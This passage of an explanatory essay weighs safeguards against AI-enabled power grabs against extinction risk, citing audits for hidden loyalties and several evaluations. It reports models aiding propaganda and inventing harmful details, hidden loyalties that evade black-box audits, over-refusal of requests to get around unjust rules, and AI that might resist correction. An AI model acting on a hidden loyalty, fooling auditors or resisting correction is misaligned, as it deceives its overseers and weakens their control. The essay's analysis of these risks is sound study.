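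To enforce the rules, auditors would check models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors want them to see each model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records of how the company made it. Separate teams would control different stages of training, so that no one could plant a loyalty alone. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal later tampering. Testers would try to plant a loyalty or obtain a version without safeguards, to see whether the defences worked together.

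How widely to share strong AI depends on what it can do. Davidson and his co-authors would give most people access to AI that is good at strategy, because its advice would help them notice and resist a plot. People who defend important systems would get hacking tools first. Several branches of government would oversee weapons-development tools, and the public would have no access to them.

A leader who wants power could try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that others would still stop opportunists, such as a chief executive who would never plan a coup from scratch but might attempt one if an unrestricted superintelligence pointed out how easy it would be. They also hope powerful people will agree to safeguards in advance, because these people don't yet know who will be in a position to seize control, and nearly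 all of them would lose if someone else did.

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill also suggests measures that would keep decisions open for longer. Major new laws and institutions could expire unless people renewed them, as Thomas Jefferson proposed for all laws after 19 years. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, whose temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its founding countries started negotiating permanent agreements five years later. Governments could also limit claims to resources in space, so that one country or company couldn't turn a brief lead into permanent dominance. MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

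Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses on the United States and is more optimistic about getting results soon. Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and adding provisions to those is easier than passing a new law. The post proposes that agencies keep records of how they use AI, that an oversight body receive automatic warnings of suspicious behaviour, and that there be limits on how many autonomous weapons one person can command. It adds that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has more reason to supervise the executive.

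### Do the safeguards work?

Nobody has tested these measures against a real attempt to seize power with AI, so the evidence comes from experiments on separate parts. The results so far are mixed for rules and fairly discouraging for outside audits, and there are almost none for wider access.

Some models refuse to help would-be dictators. *The Dictatorship Eval* tests how models respond to authoritarian requests. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a secondary account, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of them and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. A plotter could therefore choose a compliant model, although a weak one would be of little use against a government with better AI. A real plotter's requests would rarely be as easy to recognise as the test's, because much of the preparation for a coup, such as lobbying or looking for security flaws, is also ordinary, lawful work.

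AI models already help with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most models assisted at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claim more harmful.

Training AI to obey the law has a different weakness, because rulers can change the law. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that, across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They often refused after recognising why the rule might not deserve obedience. Law-following AI might therefore refuse to help a general overthrow an elected government, but also refuse to help citizens resist him once he had taken over and issued decrees.

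Researchers can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models so that auditors who only question the model fail to find them, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The paper also mentions a publicly available frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows how a hidden loyalty might look, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted one.

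Access to training data seems to help auditors a great deal. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams that could see the training data found a model's hidden objective and a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors who rely on questions also risk false alarms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a small model trained to be loyal showed that loyalty in 40% of 20 samples, but an ordinary version of the same model gave loyal-looking answers to some extreme prompts 70% of the time.

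Good audits are therefore possible, but they depend on the cooperation of a company whose leaders may be the suspects. Government inspectors could demand the data, but that creates another conflict of interest. The think tank FAI points out that the only US agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great influence over the companies. If an AI were secretly loyal to the president, the president would be in charge of the agencies looking for that loyalty.

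No one seems to have tested whether wider access to strong AI would stop a coup. The best evidence is about people refusing orders. According to Forethought's post, several South Korean commanders did so during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. That supports keeping humans in positions where they can refuse, but it doesn't show that giving citizens or legislators an AI adviser would have the same effect.

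### Where the aims agree and where they conflict

During the symposium, someone asked what people would do differently if they decided improving the future mattered more than preventing total extinction. OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples, because a slower and wiser transition to superintelligence would help with both. He did suggest that work on the rights of digital minds would seem more valuable, and work on asteroids and supervolcanoes less valuable.

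The table compares some of the main options. The entries are rough judgements about the direction of each effect, and in most cases nobody has measured its size.

| Action | Effect on the risk of extinction or AI takeover | Effect on the risk of extreme power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI development everywhere | Lowers it by giving safety research more time | Lowers it by giving institutions more time |
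| Protect whistleblowers in AI companies and government | Lowers it by exposing unsafe systems | Lowers it by exposing plots |
| Strengthen defences against engineered pandemics | Lowers it | Little direct effect |
| Buy military AI from several companies | Unclear | Lowers it |
| Give many people access to the strongest AI | May raise it by helping terrorists or reckless developers | Lowers it |
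| Train AI to refuse immoral orders | May raise it if the AI also resists correction | Lowers it |
| Combine AI development in one project | May lower it by ending races and improving security | Raises it |

*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* argues for actions that both help prevent extinction and improve the future. Cotton-Barratt thinks that a very good future requires a good process for making decisions, and that this process has to gain influence before a bad one does. Preventing takeovers by AI or by humans helps with that. Tools that help people reason and coordinate do too, and they would also help a society notice a threat of extinction. He thinks these mixed-purpose activities do more to improve the future than spreading good values or guarding against the very worst outcomes.

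Even when an action seems to serve both aims, whether it does depends on how people carry it out. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very rapid intelligence explosion, because they could lose power if the economy doubled every six months. If each can see what the other is doing, they could slow down together. But he also considers giving one country such a long lead that it could slow down without being overtaken. That would give one government a large advantage over everyone else, so he favours this plan only if power within that country is widely spread, or if a coalition of democracies holds the lead.

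Biodefence also does more for the quality of the future than its place in the table suggests. MacAskill argues that a pandemic that killed billions but not everyone might destroy democracies and leave survivors less trusting and less open-minded. Such a pandemic is also far more likely than one that causes extinction. OscarD was less sure that the effect on survivors would be bad, since they might instead become more committed to global cooperation.

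The aims conflict most over a single national or international AI project. Davidson and colleagues accept that it could reduce racing, allow more spending on safety and make the technology harder to steal. But no outsider would have AI good enough to audit the project's systems, and the army and the government would depend on one supplier. Suppose such a project cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 15% and raised the chance of rule by a few people from 10% to 20%. If a takeover would destroy all the future's value, the project would be worth having only if rule by a few would destroy less than half of that value. As in the Strong World Government case, the answer depends on how bad the rulers would be.

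Someone who still wanted a central project could make it safer. Davidson and his co-authors suggest letting several companies sell access to the project's systems, giving courts and legislators oversight, and requiring more than one person to approve the most important decisions. Governments would probably create such a project in a crisis and use whatever plan was available, so Forethought's post recommends writing one in advance.

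A less visible conflict is over what AI systems should value. A corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, is less likely to take over. But if it does whatever its controllers ask, it would also help them stage a coup. An AI with good values of its own could refuse, and might treat people better if it did take control, but it might also resist people who had good reason to correct it. MacAskill gives more weight to good values than many safety researchers do, but he admits that the trade-off is real and may be major.

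### Is improving the future a power grab?

Anyone who tries to shape the far future is also seeking influence over people who can't object. At the symposium, John said that people who work on trajectory changes are making "longterm power grabs" on behalf of their own values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. He didn't mean this as a reason to stop. He thought there might be little competition for changes that shift power only in the distant future, because powerful people compete fiercely for control today but few care who has it in a million years.

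Some longtermist projects are more like bids for power than others. Giving a superintelligence one's own moral theory would certainly be a bid for power. Requiring several people to approve a military order limits everyone, including the longtermists who propose it. Still, any rule favours some people over others, and the people who write it may not notice how much it favours them.

Tremlett voted for work on extinction partly for this reason. He was uncomfortable doing more to shape the future than making sure it exists, since visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. More moral views support preventing extinction than support any particular plan for what follows. One reader replied that if each generation's values look so bad to the next, it's unclear why the future is worth saving. But someone can distrust their own plan for the future and still expect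 later generations to do reasonably well without it.

MacAskill's own model can make a bid for power tempting because it seems to favour a single decision-maker. He calls the argument intriguing, but says people should handle it with care because centralised power has such a terrible record. In the model, a future's value is the product of five factors. If the factors are independent, the average future scores only about 0.03. If one person decides all five, and does equally well or equally badly on each, the average is about 0.17, more than five times as high, even though no individual decision is better on average.

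He also gives reasons to distrust anyone who concludes that they should be that person. Power may change what they want, flatterers may surround them, and evolution may have made people sincerely believe in their own good intentions only as long as they need to. He prefers giving influence to others, winning support through public argument, and building systems that share power.

Some participants' choices differed from their theories. John thought that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of using 1% of the universe ideally would be worth 100 times as much as preventing extinction. But he spent more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he would "really prefer not to die" in his thirties.

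Another forum user, Johannes Ackva, doubted that longtermists should have held the debate in public. He thought few actions clearly favour one aim over the other, so settling the question would change little. He also thought that discussing how to weigh extinction against other losses could make effective altruists seem out of touch to nearly everyone else trying to do good, and lose them allies. He would have preferred to seek wider support for preventing existential risks of every kind, which would mostly serve both aims.

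Ackva is probably right about how such a debate sounds to outsiders. His point about practical consequences holds for whistleblower protection and much of AI safety, but not for a central AI project or the choice between obedient AI and AI that can refuse. Officials may have to make those decisions quickly and in secret, with little to guide them if nobody has argued about the trade-off beforehand.
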